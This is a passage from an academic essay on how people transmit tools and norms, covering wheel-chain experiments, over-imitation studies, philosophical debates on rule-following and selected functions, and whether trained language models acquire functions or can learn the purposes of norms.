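### The dispute over understanding

Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, repeated part of the experiment in Lyon and found that understanding did rise along with speed. They had suspected the Lille test from early on. The problem, they explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, was that "no difference" was never the right answer for any of the ten pairs. A student who assumed that each of the three answers was right about equally often would choose it about a third of the time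 and lose those marks, whatever she knew about wheels. The Lyon team dropped that answer, wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, and added a control group who took the tests without ever having worked with the wheel.

They conclude that people improve tools partly through technical reasoning. This is the ability to work out how physical objects behave, often without putting it into words, and to apply what they learn to new situations. On this view, someone who inherits a good wheel benefits because she can see what makes it good.

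This is a serious objection to the claim that the students learned nothing, but it does not show whether understanding drove the improvement. Their understanding could also have been a by-product of spending time with better and better wheels. The Lyon experiments give this possibility some support, since people who worked alone on the wheel, inheriting nothing from others, came to understand it better than people who had never used it.

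*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third version of the experiment, run in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains. Some chains had participants explain their thinking partway through, and others passed on each person's two best wheels rather than the last two. Neither change made much difference by the later generations. The study measured understanding with the Lille test, minus the "no difference" answer, and by marking each person's written theory from 0 to 4. The theories improved clearly from the first generation to the fourth, and better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the Lille test rose only slightly and were unrelated to either the wheels or the theories.

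The amount of understanding that experimenters find evidently depends on how they test for it. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the picture test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels and the test asked them to compare wheels. That seems right, but their preferred measure, participants' written theories, has a weakness too. Someone who inherits a fast wheel with its weights near the hub can write "keep the weights near the hub" just by describing it. The theories also got worse in the fifth generation, probably because those participants knew that nobody would read them.

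A correct answer can come from different kinds of learning. A student who has seen compact wheels run fast may choose the compact wheel in a picture because she understands that weight near the rim slows the spin. Or she may only have learned to link that shape with speed, which psychologists call associative learning. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes discusses this problem in reply to a later article by Osiurak and two colleagues, who proposed that associative learning deals with events people can observe, while technical reasoning deals with things they cannot, such as forces. Heyes accepts this as part of an answer, but finds them unclear about whether technical reasoning is a special way of thinking or ordinary reasoning applied to tools.

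Brain scans do not settle the matter, because a specialised brain region may still carry out a general kind of thinking. Heyes is equally critical of researchers who explain improvement by copying, because they define copying by the match between two people's behaviour and leave open what happens in the copier's head. A better test would use a wheel that looks like the fast ones but whose physics make it slow, so that people relying on association would judge it differently from people who understand how the wheel works.

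### Steps that do nothing

People very often copy steps that plainly achieve nothing when they watch someone use a tool, which suggests that they don't always reason about how the tool works. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, gave the same puzzle box to young chimpanzees at an African sanctuary and to children aged three and four. A human demonstrator used a tool to get a reward out of the box, including both necessary and useless steps. When the box was opaque, so that neither group could see which steps mattered, both often copied everything. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped the useless steps, but the children still copied them.

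Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, named the behaviour and tried to stop it through training and instruction. They first taught children aged three to five to identify unnecessary actions, such as an adult stroking the side of a plastic jar with a feather before taking out a toy. The children then watched an adult operate a new object with a visible mechanism. They still copied the adult's unnecessary steps, even when the adult told them to copy only what was necessary.

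How much people copy depends on the task. *Face-to-face learning enhances the social transmission of information* reports an experiment with a layered puzzle box. Taken together, children and adults reproduced 46 per cent of the unnecessary actions on their first attempt, 40 per cent on the second and 38 per cent on the third. On the first layer of the box, adults copied 58 per cent of these actions and children 43 per cent.

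The presence of a watching experimenter does not fully explain why people copy useless steps. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, disguised a puzzle box as a public exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. A team member posing as a visitor opened it while someone approached. Most of the children and most of the adults who then tried the box copied every useless step, although nobody had told them to copy or that they were in an experiment.

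Over-imitation, the copying of useless actions, is widespread but not uniform. According to *How Do Hunter-Gatherer Children Learn Subsistence Skills?*, San children in southern Africa and Aboriginal children in Australia over-imitated as often as preschoolers in Brisbane. Aka forager children in central Africa over-imitated much less than the children of their farming neighbours, the Ngandu, and less than Aka adults, but even they were more likely than not to perform the useless actions.

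### Mistaken belief or a learned norm

Lyons and his colleagues think that children copy the useless steps because they believe the steps work. In a later paper, Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues propose that a child who sees an adult act deliberately on an unfamiliar object automatically treats each action as part of what makes the object work. This assumption is usually right, since adults seldom do pointless things on purpose, and it would help a child learn to use objects whose workings she cannot see. It misleads her only when the adult includes a useless step.

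The failed warnings fit this explanation, because a child who thinks every step is necessary will still do every step when asked to do only the necessary ones. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* cites another finding that supports it. Children copied less when the adult used one tool for the useless action and another for the useful one, circling a bottle with a string but hooking out the reward with a pipe cleaner. When one tool does both jobs, the useless action may look more like part of the mechanism.

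Ben Kenward and his colleagues argued in 2011 that children are learning a norm instead. On their account, the adult seems to the child to be showing how people are supposed to open the box, so the child can copy the extra taps without thinking that they release the reward. Adults do the same when they clink glasses before drinking. This explanation fits the findings on age better. If over-imitation came only from mistaken beliefs about mechanisms, it should fade as people learn more about how things work, but *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do. Speidel, Zimmermann and Green (2021) found an increase with age even among preschoolers, though they attribute part of it to basic mental abilities that are still developing. A younger child may leave out a step because she has forgotten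 it.

A child who believes that the taps are part of doing the task properly could take "only what you have to do" to include them, so copying the taps despite the warnings is weaker evidence against norm learning than it first seems.

Keupp and colleagues ran a more telling test in 2016, in which copying had a downside. Children became selective about which useless steps they copied. A child who thought a step was needed to get the reward would have had good reason to do it anyway, so skipping it suggests that she expected to succeed without it. This is evidence that over-imitating children often know more about the box than their copying suggests. It isn't conclusive, because a downside may also make a child look at the box more carefully and correct a mistaken belief. A downside doesn't always stop the copying either, since children sometimes copy irrelevant actions so faithfully that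 they put the goal itself at risk (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018).

Both explanations may be right at different moments. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, children copied kind and unkind demonstrators equally at first, but favoured the kind demonstrator's method once they knew there was more than one way to solve the task. They may begin by copying to find out what works, and follow their social preferences once they discover they have a choice.

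A child who has learned the taps as a norm conforms to it, and may know that the taps do nothing to the box. She still doesn't know why anyone would want them there. The experimenters added the useless steps to see whether she would copy them, so there is no other purpose for her to discover.

### The instrumental and the ritual stance

*Tradition and Invention*, by Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse, offers a broader account, in which people take two stances when they watch others. In the instrumental stance, a learner assumes that each action contributes to a goal in a way she could in principle discover, so she attends to the result and feels free to change the method. In the ritual stance, she assumes that at least some actions have no discoverable connection to a goal, and she copies the details closely because she wants to belong to the group.

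The difference lies in what the learner expects, so the same action can prompt either stance. Learners are more likely to see an action sequence as conventional if it ends where it began, if several people perform it in unison, or if someone remarks that people always do it that way. They are more likely to take the instrumental stance if the action has a clear goal. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* likewise reports that children adjust their copying according to whether they are learning a skill or a social convention.

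Jagiello and colleagues retell the story of Sylvia, who always cut both ends off a ham before roasting it because her mother had done so. Years later her mother saw her do it and was astonished, because she herself had cut the ham only to fit it into a small roasting tin. Sylvia might have supposed that the cuts let the juices run, or that they marked her family's origins, and either guess would have fitted everything she had seen. She could have got the answer by asking, but a learner in the ritual stance has little reason to ask, because she doesn't expect the action to have a practical explanation.

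Their main argument for a ritual stance is that if people always copied with a goal in mind, they would gradually drop steps that made no difference to the result, and practices with no practical effect would disappear. Yet many such practices have lasted for a very long time. The argument is plausible, but it depends on people being able to tell which steps make no difference. Even purely goal-directed learners would keep a useless step if they couldn't test it or if leaving it out seemed risky.

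The theory is also hard to test in particular cases. Under the theory, most learning mixes the two stances, often in quick succession, so almost any amount of copying could fit some mixture. To test it, researchers must specify the cues in advance and then check whether changing them changes how closely people copy.

If the theory is broadly right, human learners sometimes stop looking for a norm's purpose even when they could find it. A Yasawan woman who found it odd to be asked why she avoided shark may have treated the taboo this way. The ritual stance preserves details whose function nobody knows. This is useful if the details matter, as they may in manioc processing, but wasteful if they were only ever needed because a roasting tin was small.

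### From twenty minutes to centuries

In Lille, a session with the wheel lasted about 20 minutes. Chains that built slow wheels did not starve or lose members to better chains, and students still passed their wheels to the next person. All the selection therefore came from students deciding which arrangements to keep. Over centuries, practices can also spread because the groups that hold them grow or because neighbours imitate those groups, but neither can happen in a chain of five people.

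The laboratory experiments also leave out changes in the environment. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who copies a technique without its rationale may succeed while the situation stays the same, but get stuck when the materials run out or the task changes. The Lille students used the same track throughout. If the experimenters had changed it halfway down the chain, they could have seen whether a student with a complete theory adapted faster than one with only a good wheel. That would have been closer to the problem of a norm that persists after the environment it suited has changed.

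Högberg and colleagues add that the participants were literate, had studied some physics at school, and never touched the wheel. Some were so absorbed in the screen that they were surprised to discover the real wheel in front of them. Someone who has made and used bows since childhood learns under very different conditions.

Norms bring a further difficulty because other people enforce them. A visitor who skipped the useless steps at the zoo didn't face gossip or lose anyone's help. Puzzle-box studies can show how readily people pick up a pointless action from a single demonstration. But a community has to keep the action going after the demonstrator has left, and real communities do this partly through sanctions.

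People also explain things to one another. Garfield and Lew-Levy's *Teaching is associated with the transmission of opaque culture and leadership* analyses 277 descriptions of social learning in 23 egalitarian hunter-gatherer societies. It defines "opaque culture" as norms, values and beliefs that a learner cannot easily infer by watching, which is broader than the causal opacity of a recipe. In these descriptions, people passed on opaque culture mainly by teaching, and practical skills both by teaching and by letting others watch and imitate. The true difference could be smaller, because ethnographers may notice a lecture on good behaviour more readily than a child silently learning it. Still, a silent demonstration with a box is a poor model of how children learn what their community values.

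*Ekila* is a set of ideas that guides conduct and cooperation among the Mbendjele BaYaka of the Congo Basin. Children first encounter it by overhearing remarks about it and noticing which foods their parents avoid. As the children grow more curious, adults give them advice and explanations, but these may still convey only the stated reasons for the norms, not their actual purposes.

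## Philosophical arguments about rules, understanding and history

When an adult explains a rule to a child with words and examples, the child could understand them in more than one way. Since the 1950s, philosophers have argued about what makes one way correct. Several of their answers appeal to the history of the community that upholds the rule or of the lineage that follows it. If those answers are right, it is unclear which rule a system without that history could be following.

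### Why finite behaviour fits many rules

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher training a pupil to continue number series. The pupil has added 2 correctly in every exercise up to 1,000. Asked to continue past 1,000, he writes 1,000, 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't see the problem, because he thinks he is carrying on as before. He understood the instruction the way other people would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000 and 6 up to 3,000", and nothing he wrote earlier conflicts with that reading.

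The teacher could try to prevent such mistakes with an interpretation, meaning a further rule for applying the first one. Wittgenstein's example is a table that pairs words with pictures. Readers normally look straight across from word to picture, and someone could add arrows to show them how. But a reader could misread the arrows too, so the arrows would also need an explanation. If people had to interpret every rule before following it, nobody could start. Wittgenstein concludes that people must be able to grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that they show this grasp in what they do and what they correct.

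Saul Kripke turned this into a puzzle about arithmetic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a function, "quus", which gives *x* + *y* if both numbers are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 36 | 56 | 56 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

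A person asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she may always have meant "quus", a function that matches addition on every sum she has done before but gives 5 for this one, so 5 would have been the correct answer. More practice wouldn't help, because if she had added numbers up to a million, the sceptic could define a function that departs from addition above a million.

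She might answer that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way. She might instead say that she is disposed to answer 125. Kripke replies that her dispositions are finite and include her mistakes, such as forgetting to carry. They also concern what she *will* say rather than what she *should* say. A calculator would not settle the matter either, because it has a limited range and can break, and its physical workings alone do not determine which outputs are errors. People call an output an error because the designer intended a different one.

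The sceptic can accept that addition is the better bet, but he asks what fact about the woman makes it true that she meant addition. Someone who wants to know what a norm is for usually has a more ordinary problem, which can also be stated mathematically. She assumes there is a fact to find but lacks the evidence to find it. The two problems need different solutions, because a fact about the past might determine a norm's purpose even if nobody alive could discover it.

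Kripke's answer, which he finds in Wittgenstein, is that no fact about an isolated person settles what she means. Other people say that she is adding if her answers agree with theirs often enough, and they correct her when they don't. This explains how a community can judge that a learner has gone wrong, but it gives nobody a standard for judging that the whole community has gone wrong.

### Acting because of a pattern

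The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars addressed a similar regress in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954). If learning a language meant learning to obey its rules, a child would first have to understand the rules, which would itself require a language. Sellars thought the regress came from recognising only two possibilities, that someone happens to conform to a rule or that she has it in mind and obeys it. He put a third between them, pattern-governed behaviour, in which a creature does something because the action belongs to a pattern, without having any idea of the pattern.

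His example is the dance of the honeybee, which directs other bees to food. Each turn and waggle occurs because it is part of the dance. The dance as a whole helped earlier colonies feed themselves, which is why bees today have nervous systems that produce it. The bee therefore does not conform to the dance by accident, even though it knows nothing about the dance.

In a later essay, *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), Sellars applied the idea to children. A clock can't obey a rule, so saying that it ought to chime on the quarter hour implies that someone ought to keep it in order. Likewise, a parent who knows how people ought to respond corrects a child until the child does too. The child then responds this way because of the rule, although at first only the parent understands it.

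The people who train an assistant model are in roughly the position of the parent in Sellars's account of children. They reward answers that meet the standards they have in mind, and the resulting system conforms because of those standards, whether or not it understands them. But Sellars's account depends on a trainer who understands the pattern, and for some inherited practices there may be no such person. The Yasawan women who passed on the fish taboos could seldom say accurately what the taboos were for.

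Daniel Dennett uses "competence without comprehension" to describe behaviour that serves a purpose the agent doesn't understand. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest, which leaves more food for the cuckoo, but no cuckoo has ever understood this. Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, because it explains the behaviour although no creature ever had it in mind. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares such cases with lifts. Human operators once followed written instructions, such as keeping the doors shut between floors. Engineers then built lifts that behave the same way without reading anything, and in this case the engineers understood the reasons for the behaviour.

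Dennett extends the idea to culture with a remark by the French philosopher Alain about Breton fishing boats. Builders copy the boats that return, and badly made boats sink before anyone copies them, so the sea in effect designs the boats. The builders, like the students with their wheel in Lille, know what a boat is for, but they may not know what a particular curve of the hull is for. Dennett thinks comprehension comes in degrees and consists of many smaller competences, so he would not expect a sharp line between copying a practice and understanding it.

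Kripke's sceptic can still object. Saying that a bee acts because of a pattern doesn't specify which pattern, and the bee's past dances fit indefinitely many.

### What a hoverfly is supposed to do

Ruth Millikan proposed a solution in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990), based on the selected-function theory, which she helped to develop. According to this theory, a trait's function is the effect it was selected for. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping. Pumping is therefore still the function of a diseased heart that can't pump, which is why it makes sense to call the heart defective. The theory bases a standard of correctness on history without assuming that anyone had a purpose in mind.

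A male hoverfly hovers until a female passes, then darts off to intercept her. Because females are similar in size and speed, biologists could work out the turn he needs to make: 180 degrees away from her, minus about a tenth of the speed, in degrees per second, at which her image crosses his eye. If her image moves at 300 degrees per second, he should turn 180 − 30 = 150 degrees. Nobody supposes that the fly does this calculation or thinks about geometry.

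Millikan then constructs the equivalent of quus. Suppose that by chance no hoverfly had ever met a female whose image moved at between 500 and 510 degrees a second. All the ancestors' successful turns would then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which differs from the ordinary rule only in that range. But the ancestors caught females because their turns fitted the geometry of interception, and the extra clause about 500 to 510 degrees adds nothing to that explanation. So a male that meets such a female today is supposed to turn as the ordinary rule requires, and he makes a mistake if he does something else, even though no earlier case covered his situation.

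Millikan's theory doesn't restrict creatures to their ancestors' purposes. Her example is the rat, which avoids any food whose taste preceded an illness. A rat that falls ill after eating soap is afterwards supposed to avoid soap, even if no earlier rat ever ate any. Rats inherited the learning mechanism because it kept their ancestors from being poisoned again, and that older function is why the rat is supposed to follow the new rule. Millikan argues that human learning can produce new purposes in a similar way. By extension, a child can presumably acquire a purpose connected with traffic lights.

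The best-known difficulty concerns properties that always occurred together. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, which in their ancestors' ponds were generally flies. Jerry Fodor argued in *A Theory of Content* (1990) that natural selection can't distinguish frogs that are meant to catch flies from frogs that are meant to catch small dark things, since both kinds would have eaten the same things. Millikan replies that the ancestors survived because what they swallowed was food. Karen Neander agreed with Millikan that selection history fixes the function, but preferred to describe that function in terms closer to what the frog's eye can detect.

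The same test applies to customs, with the same uncertainty. If Yasawan communities kept the taboos because they prevented poisoning, then avoiding toxin, rather than avoiding sharks as such, explains why the taboos survived. A woman who ate a shark that a laboratory had certified as safe would break the taboo without defeating its function. The two-day wait in manioc processing may have survived both because it improves the bread and because it reduces cyanide, in which case it has two functions.

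### Swampman and the trained network

If functions come from history, something without the history should lack them. In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), Donald Davidson imagines that lightning strikes a dead tree beside him in a swamp. It destroys him and, by coincidence, rearranges the tree's molecules into an exact replica of him, called Swampman. The replica appears to greet Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference. Yet Davidson argues that the replica doesn't recognise anyone, because it has never met them, and doesn't mean anything by its words, because it never learned them.

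Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, but selected-function theorists extend the result to Swampman's organs. His heart pumps blood, but no ancestor's heart explains why he has one, so on their theory pumping isn't its function. Many readers have taken this as a sign that the theory is wrong. Its defenders answer that some facts about a thing depend on its past. Davidson points out that skin identical to sunburnt skin isn't sunburnt if something other than the sun burned it.

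The relevant difference between Swampman and a trained network is that Swampman came about by chance, while the network has its particular weights because earlier ones did worse at a task. The closest equivalent to Swampman would be a network whose randomly chosen weights happened to match a trained model's exactly.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training "a form of artificial selection". They argue that settings that reduce prediction error are more likely to persist, much as traits that raise fitness are. The comparison is loose, because natural selection works on a population whose members reproduce at different rates, while the usual training procedure adjusts a single network step by step. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, were unsure whether training counts as selection. They added that it may not need to count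 as selection to create functions, because on some leading theories, such as Nicholas Shea's, learning can create them by itself. On such a theory, even Swampman could start acquiring functions as he learned from his surroundings.

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the internal states of a language model can be about anything outside language. In an old illustration of the problem, someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary goes from symbol to symbol without ever finding out what any of them stands for. They answer that a state must meet two conditions. First, it must carry information about the thing in question. Text does carry information about the world, because people who live in the world wrote it, and most people's thoughts about enriched uranium depend on testimony too. Second, a history must have given the state the function of carrying that information,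 since otherwise nothing would count as an error.

Next-word prediction doesn't obviously supply the second part, because the model only has to match a text to succeed. Coelho Mollo and Millière look instead to the later stage of training, in which people rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness. A false answer then fails by a standard outside language. They suggest, more tentatively, that prediction may be enough in a closed domain. A network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, apparently because that helped it predict the next legal move.

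Millikan's own test raises a problem for the argument about rankings. A given setting was kept because raters preferred the answers it produced. Where they preferred a pleasing falsehood to an unwelcome truth, truth is not part of the explanation, just as the quoverfly clause was not. Coelho Mollo and Millière can fairly reply that a function doesn't have to succeed every time. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, yet the reaction is still for detecting predators. But this reply works only if truth explains a good part of the raters' preferences, which depends on what they were able to check.

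The argument about norms has to account for this difference. Training may well give a model functions, but they will be the functions that its training selected. Suppose a model learns to tell pregnant women in Fiji not to eat moray eel. The settings that produce this answer survived because it matched a text or pleased a rater, whereas the taboo may have survived because it protected mothers from poisoning. The model's function therefore differs from the taboo's, even though both lead to the same advice.

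Some critics think the whole approach starts from the wrong place. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that a list of conditions, such as a causal link or a selection history, only describes how words connect to the world and does not itself connect them. That is true, but the description can still be correct. Wojciech Kryszak's comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post is harder to dismiss. He pointed out that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until they guide a machine successfully, and asked what the difference is. When it comes to merely having a function, there may be little difference. Functions are easy to acquire on this theory, so having one is weak evidence of a mind.

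A different proposal does not rely on history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, argues that an AI system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. The function of an internal part of the system is whatever it contributes to that use, whether or not the engineers know about it. The abstract compares this to Roman concrete, which lasts in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans did not know about these minerals, but they wanted concrete that would last, and the minerals serve that aim.

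This seems to better explain why people call a chatbot's false answer a malfunction, since they usually care what the system is doing for them now, whatever its training rewarded. For norms, the proposal resembles the appeal to the designer's intention in the case of traffic lights. It works as well as that appeal did, but it doesn't help with a taboo that nobody designed. By its standard, Swampman's heart could acquire a function as soon as a surgeon transplanted it into someone who needed one.

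### Having a function and knowing one

A male hoverfly follows a rule for intercepting other hoverflies without knowing the rule. The biologists who discovered it know what the fly's turn is for, although neither they nor their ancestors ever intercepted hoverflies this way. Having a purpose is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing about it. Knowing about a purpose also doesn't require caring about it, since a biologist can understand exactly why the fly turns without wanting it to succeed.

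Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly separate representation from understanding. Some cells in the visual cortex of mammals represent edges, and on their theory those cells have the function of detecting edges because of natural selection, but the cells don't understand edges. Likewise, they argue, a language model's internal states may have content without giving the model understanding. Their post adds that a model with an unusual training history might track features of the world that help it predict text or earn reward but match no human concept.

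Even if evolution gave human norms their purposes, it doesn't follow that artificial systems can't know those purposes because they did not evolve. At most, history determines what a norm's purpose is. Whether someone can discover that purpose depends on the evidence they have and their ability to use it. Biologists, for example, can learn what a hoverfly's traits are for even though humans have a different evolutionary history.

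A more careful version of the argument survives. To know what a taboo is for, a system must be able to think about poison, pregnancy and fish. If thoughts get their content from history, the system needs some history that connects its states to those things, but this need not be the history that produced the taboo. A newly formed Swampman would fail this requirement. After some years of eating, reading and being corrected, he would meet it on a theory like Shea's, and could then read the Fijian study and learn why women there avoid shark, despite having no ancestors. Whether a language model meets the requirement depends on how one judges the argument about training.

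A learner that, unlike Swampman, does not begin as a duplicate of a human must still infer the purposes of norms from evidence. The biologists faced the problem that Kripke's sceptic raises, because the turns they had filmed fitted many rules. They could settle on one rule because they also knew other facts, including how fast females fly and what a male gains by reaching a female. In Fiji, the Henrichs used toxicology and medical histories in the same way.

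A person who has lived by a norm may know its purpose more deeply than someone who learned it second-hand, when the purpose is one she can feel, such as the comfort of company at a funeral. But the harm done by cyanide and ciguatera is hidden, so people who lived by the norms that guard against them had little advantage over the chemist in knowing what those norms were for.

### Norm-following as learned prediction

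In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) model people as if they had a language model in their heads. This reverses the question philosophers usually ask, which is whether a machine could follow norms as people do. They ask readers to judge the model by its usefulness and do not claim that it shows how humans "really are". In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) restate the theory and argue that it does better than theories in which people maximise some reward.

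In their model, a person normally predicts what someone like her would do and does it, rather than comparing the consequences of her options. In effect, she answers three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?

Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. The model combines what she sees with relevant memories, such as that she is hungry and likes apples, and predicts that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden has the same effect, but she will recall it in many more situations. She doesn't need a memory to stop her from eating the plate, because the network already contains that kind of general knowledge. Some norms work like the remembered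 prohibition, and people can state them. Others, such as how close to stand to someone, the network has learned through repetition, and people follow them without being able to put them into words.

The formal definitions build on Millikan's later work on conventions, which she describes as patterns that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. The test for this is a thought experiment in which a fraction *f* of someone's memories of people doing *a* are replaced with memories of people doing *b*. If the person's behaviour is conventional, they become more likely to do *b* as *f* rises. A sanction is information from other people that changes which action is more probable. It needn't reach the offender. For example, someone who hears from a friend that the prime minister behaved disgracefully learns what prime ministers may not do. Behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning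 encourages it and that convention holds even among strangers.

None of these definitions mentions a purpose. Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can be useful, and give the example of dietary rules that may have protected people from disease long before anyone knew why. But on their account, people follow a useful rule in the same way as an arbitrary one. In support, they cite a study of the Hadza of Tanzania, who make effective hunting bows. Expert bow makers in the study did not know some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

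That is good evidence that skilled people often lack a theory of what they are doing. It is weaker evidence that purposes play no part, because a hunter knows what a bow is for and can see whether it shoots well. Judging a bow by its performance involves more than continuing a pattern.

If the theory is right about ordinary conformity, a language model is not greatly disadvantaged by lacking an evolutionary past. People also get their norms from the culture around them, and the model has absorbed much of that culture from text. Leibo and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. In 2016, safety researchers treated this as a hard problem because they expected to have to write down every exception. A language model already has the relevant common sense, and its owner can simply tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

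The most serious objection, drawn from Kripke's treatment of dispositions, is that predicting what people will do is different from knowing what they should do. Leibo and colleagues answer its simplest form. Many drivers speed, so a good predictor of traffic would predict speeding, but that doesn't make speeding correct, because on their account the standard comes from patterns of approval and disapproval. But these sanctions are also just something people do, so the same objection applies to them. As with Kripke's community of adders, the theory has no further standard by which a community's sanctions could be mistaken.

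The theory defines appropriate behaviour as what a person like oneself does in a situation like one's own. This works for table manners, because if everyone approves of holding the fork in the left hand, there is nothing more to get wrong. It doesn't work for food. Henrich reports that in parts of Africa, local ways of processing manioc raise its cyanide content. A cook who follows the local practice acts appropriately by the theory's definition, and her neighbours won't disapprove, but she is still poisoning her family. On a selected-function account, the practice can fail at what manioc processing is for, at least if it descends from methods that spread because they removed poison. If it doesn't, one can still say that it fails at what the cook wants, which is to feed her children safely.

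Leibo and colleagues could say that thinking about purposes is a learned practice. They treat standards of evidence as norms, and note that some communities, especially scientific ones, have come to rely on feedback from the physical world. A cook in such a community would predict that a person like her has the flour tested. This is a reasonable account of how people come to look for a mistake, but it doesn't explain what makes the practice a mistake, since the flour was just as poisonous before anyone approved of testing it.

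It is also unclear how much the theory explains. Leibo and colleagues argue that it is simpler than its rivals because it needs only one mechanism. But a large enough network can learn to reproduce almost any pattern of behaviour, including that of someone who works out what a norm is for and then breaks it for good reason. The theory is less simple than it looks, because the complexity has moved into the network and the text that trained it. Some of the people who wrote that text had thought hard about the purposes of norms. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that their approach explains less about how culture began, or about children who haven't yet acquired it. A model that starts from an existing culture can't show whether anyone needed to understand purposes to produce one.

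## Evidence on what humans inherit and what they learn

Children, unlike machines, learn their community's norms with brains that natural selection shaped. If part of the brain evolved specifically for norms, a machine trained on the same culture would lack that part. If children instead come to understand norms through general-purpose learning and conversation, a machine might be able to do something similar.

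### An inherited system for norms

Maciej Chudek and Joseph Henrich, like Daniel Kelly and Taylor Davis, think that genetic evolution gave humans a norm psychology, a set of mental processes specialised for norms. On this nativist view, children learn norms from the people around them but inherit the mental processes for learning them. The proposed explanation is that once groups lived by norms, those norms became a selection pressure on human genes, because people who learned the local rules quickly could join in finding food, raising children and dealing with outsiders, and so fared better than those who didn't.

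An early model by Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposes two innate mechanisms. The first detects signs that a norm exists, infers what it requires, and passes that rule to the second. The second stores the rule, detects when it applies, and motivates the person to comply and to punish people who don't. This motivation arises automatically once the rule is stored, just as a person whose disgust system has registered something as disgusting avoids it without needing a further reason.

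No part of this model represents what a rule is for. A woman with only this equipment could learn the Yasawan taboo on eating moray eel, follow it for life and scold her daughters into following it, without any belief about poison. Thinking about purposes would presumably require explicit reasoning, which Sripada and Stich treat as a partly separate system. So even if the nativists are right, people inherit an aptitude for learning rules and a drive to follow them, and they still have to work out what the rules are for.

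In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023), Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist who rejects the nativist view, groups the evidence for it under four headings. Norms exist in every known culture. They govern matters that affect survival and reproduction, such as food, sex and status. Children master them early: three-year-olds protest when a puppet handles an object differently from an adult they have just watched, and six-year-olds will make a sacrifice to punish someone who divides things unequally between other people. Finally, people seem to follow norms as ends in themselves. In anonymous laboratory games, they give money to strangers they will never meet again and pay to punish players who contribute nothing.

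### Norms as a learned skill

Heyes accepts nearly all of these findings but doubts that they are evidence of genetic inheritance. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation could each have arrived at norms by ordinary learning. Reading is important in many societies even though it is too recent for anyone to have inherited a mechanism dedicated to it. For early development, she applies a test that Noam Chomsky made famous in the study of language. If a skill appears before a child has encountered enough information to learn it, the child must have inherited some of that information. But children encounter a great deal of information about norms, even from adults who aren't trying to teach, because adults reveal their attitudes through tone of voice and passing remarks about other people.

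Her own account has two layers. The lower one consists of processes that humans share with many other animals, such as learning from reward and preferring what is familiar. She imagines a Victorian child who learns to stand whenever an adult enters the room. At first the child stands because doing so earns attention and smiles. After many repetitions, the feeling of getting up in that setting becomes rewarding in itself. If this is right, people can acquire intrinsic motivation to follow a norm through the same kind of learning that gives them food preferences.

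The upper layer is what Heyes calls a cognitive gadget, a distinctively human way of thinking that children build through social interaction. They start to represent what other people expect and to reason with concepts such as "allowed" and "required". This ability develops from more general reasoning and an understanding of other minds, mostly through talking to people. Chinese children, for example, show indirect reciprocity at age three and German children at five, where indirect reciprocity means favouring someone they have seen help a third party. In Western samples, children whose parents use more auxiliary verbs such as "must" and "should" also use more of them themselves. But parents and children also share genes, so the second finding fits either theory.

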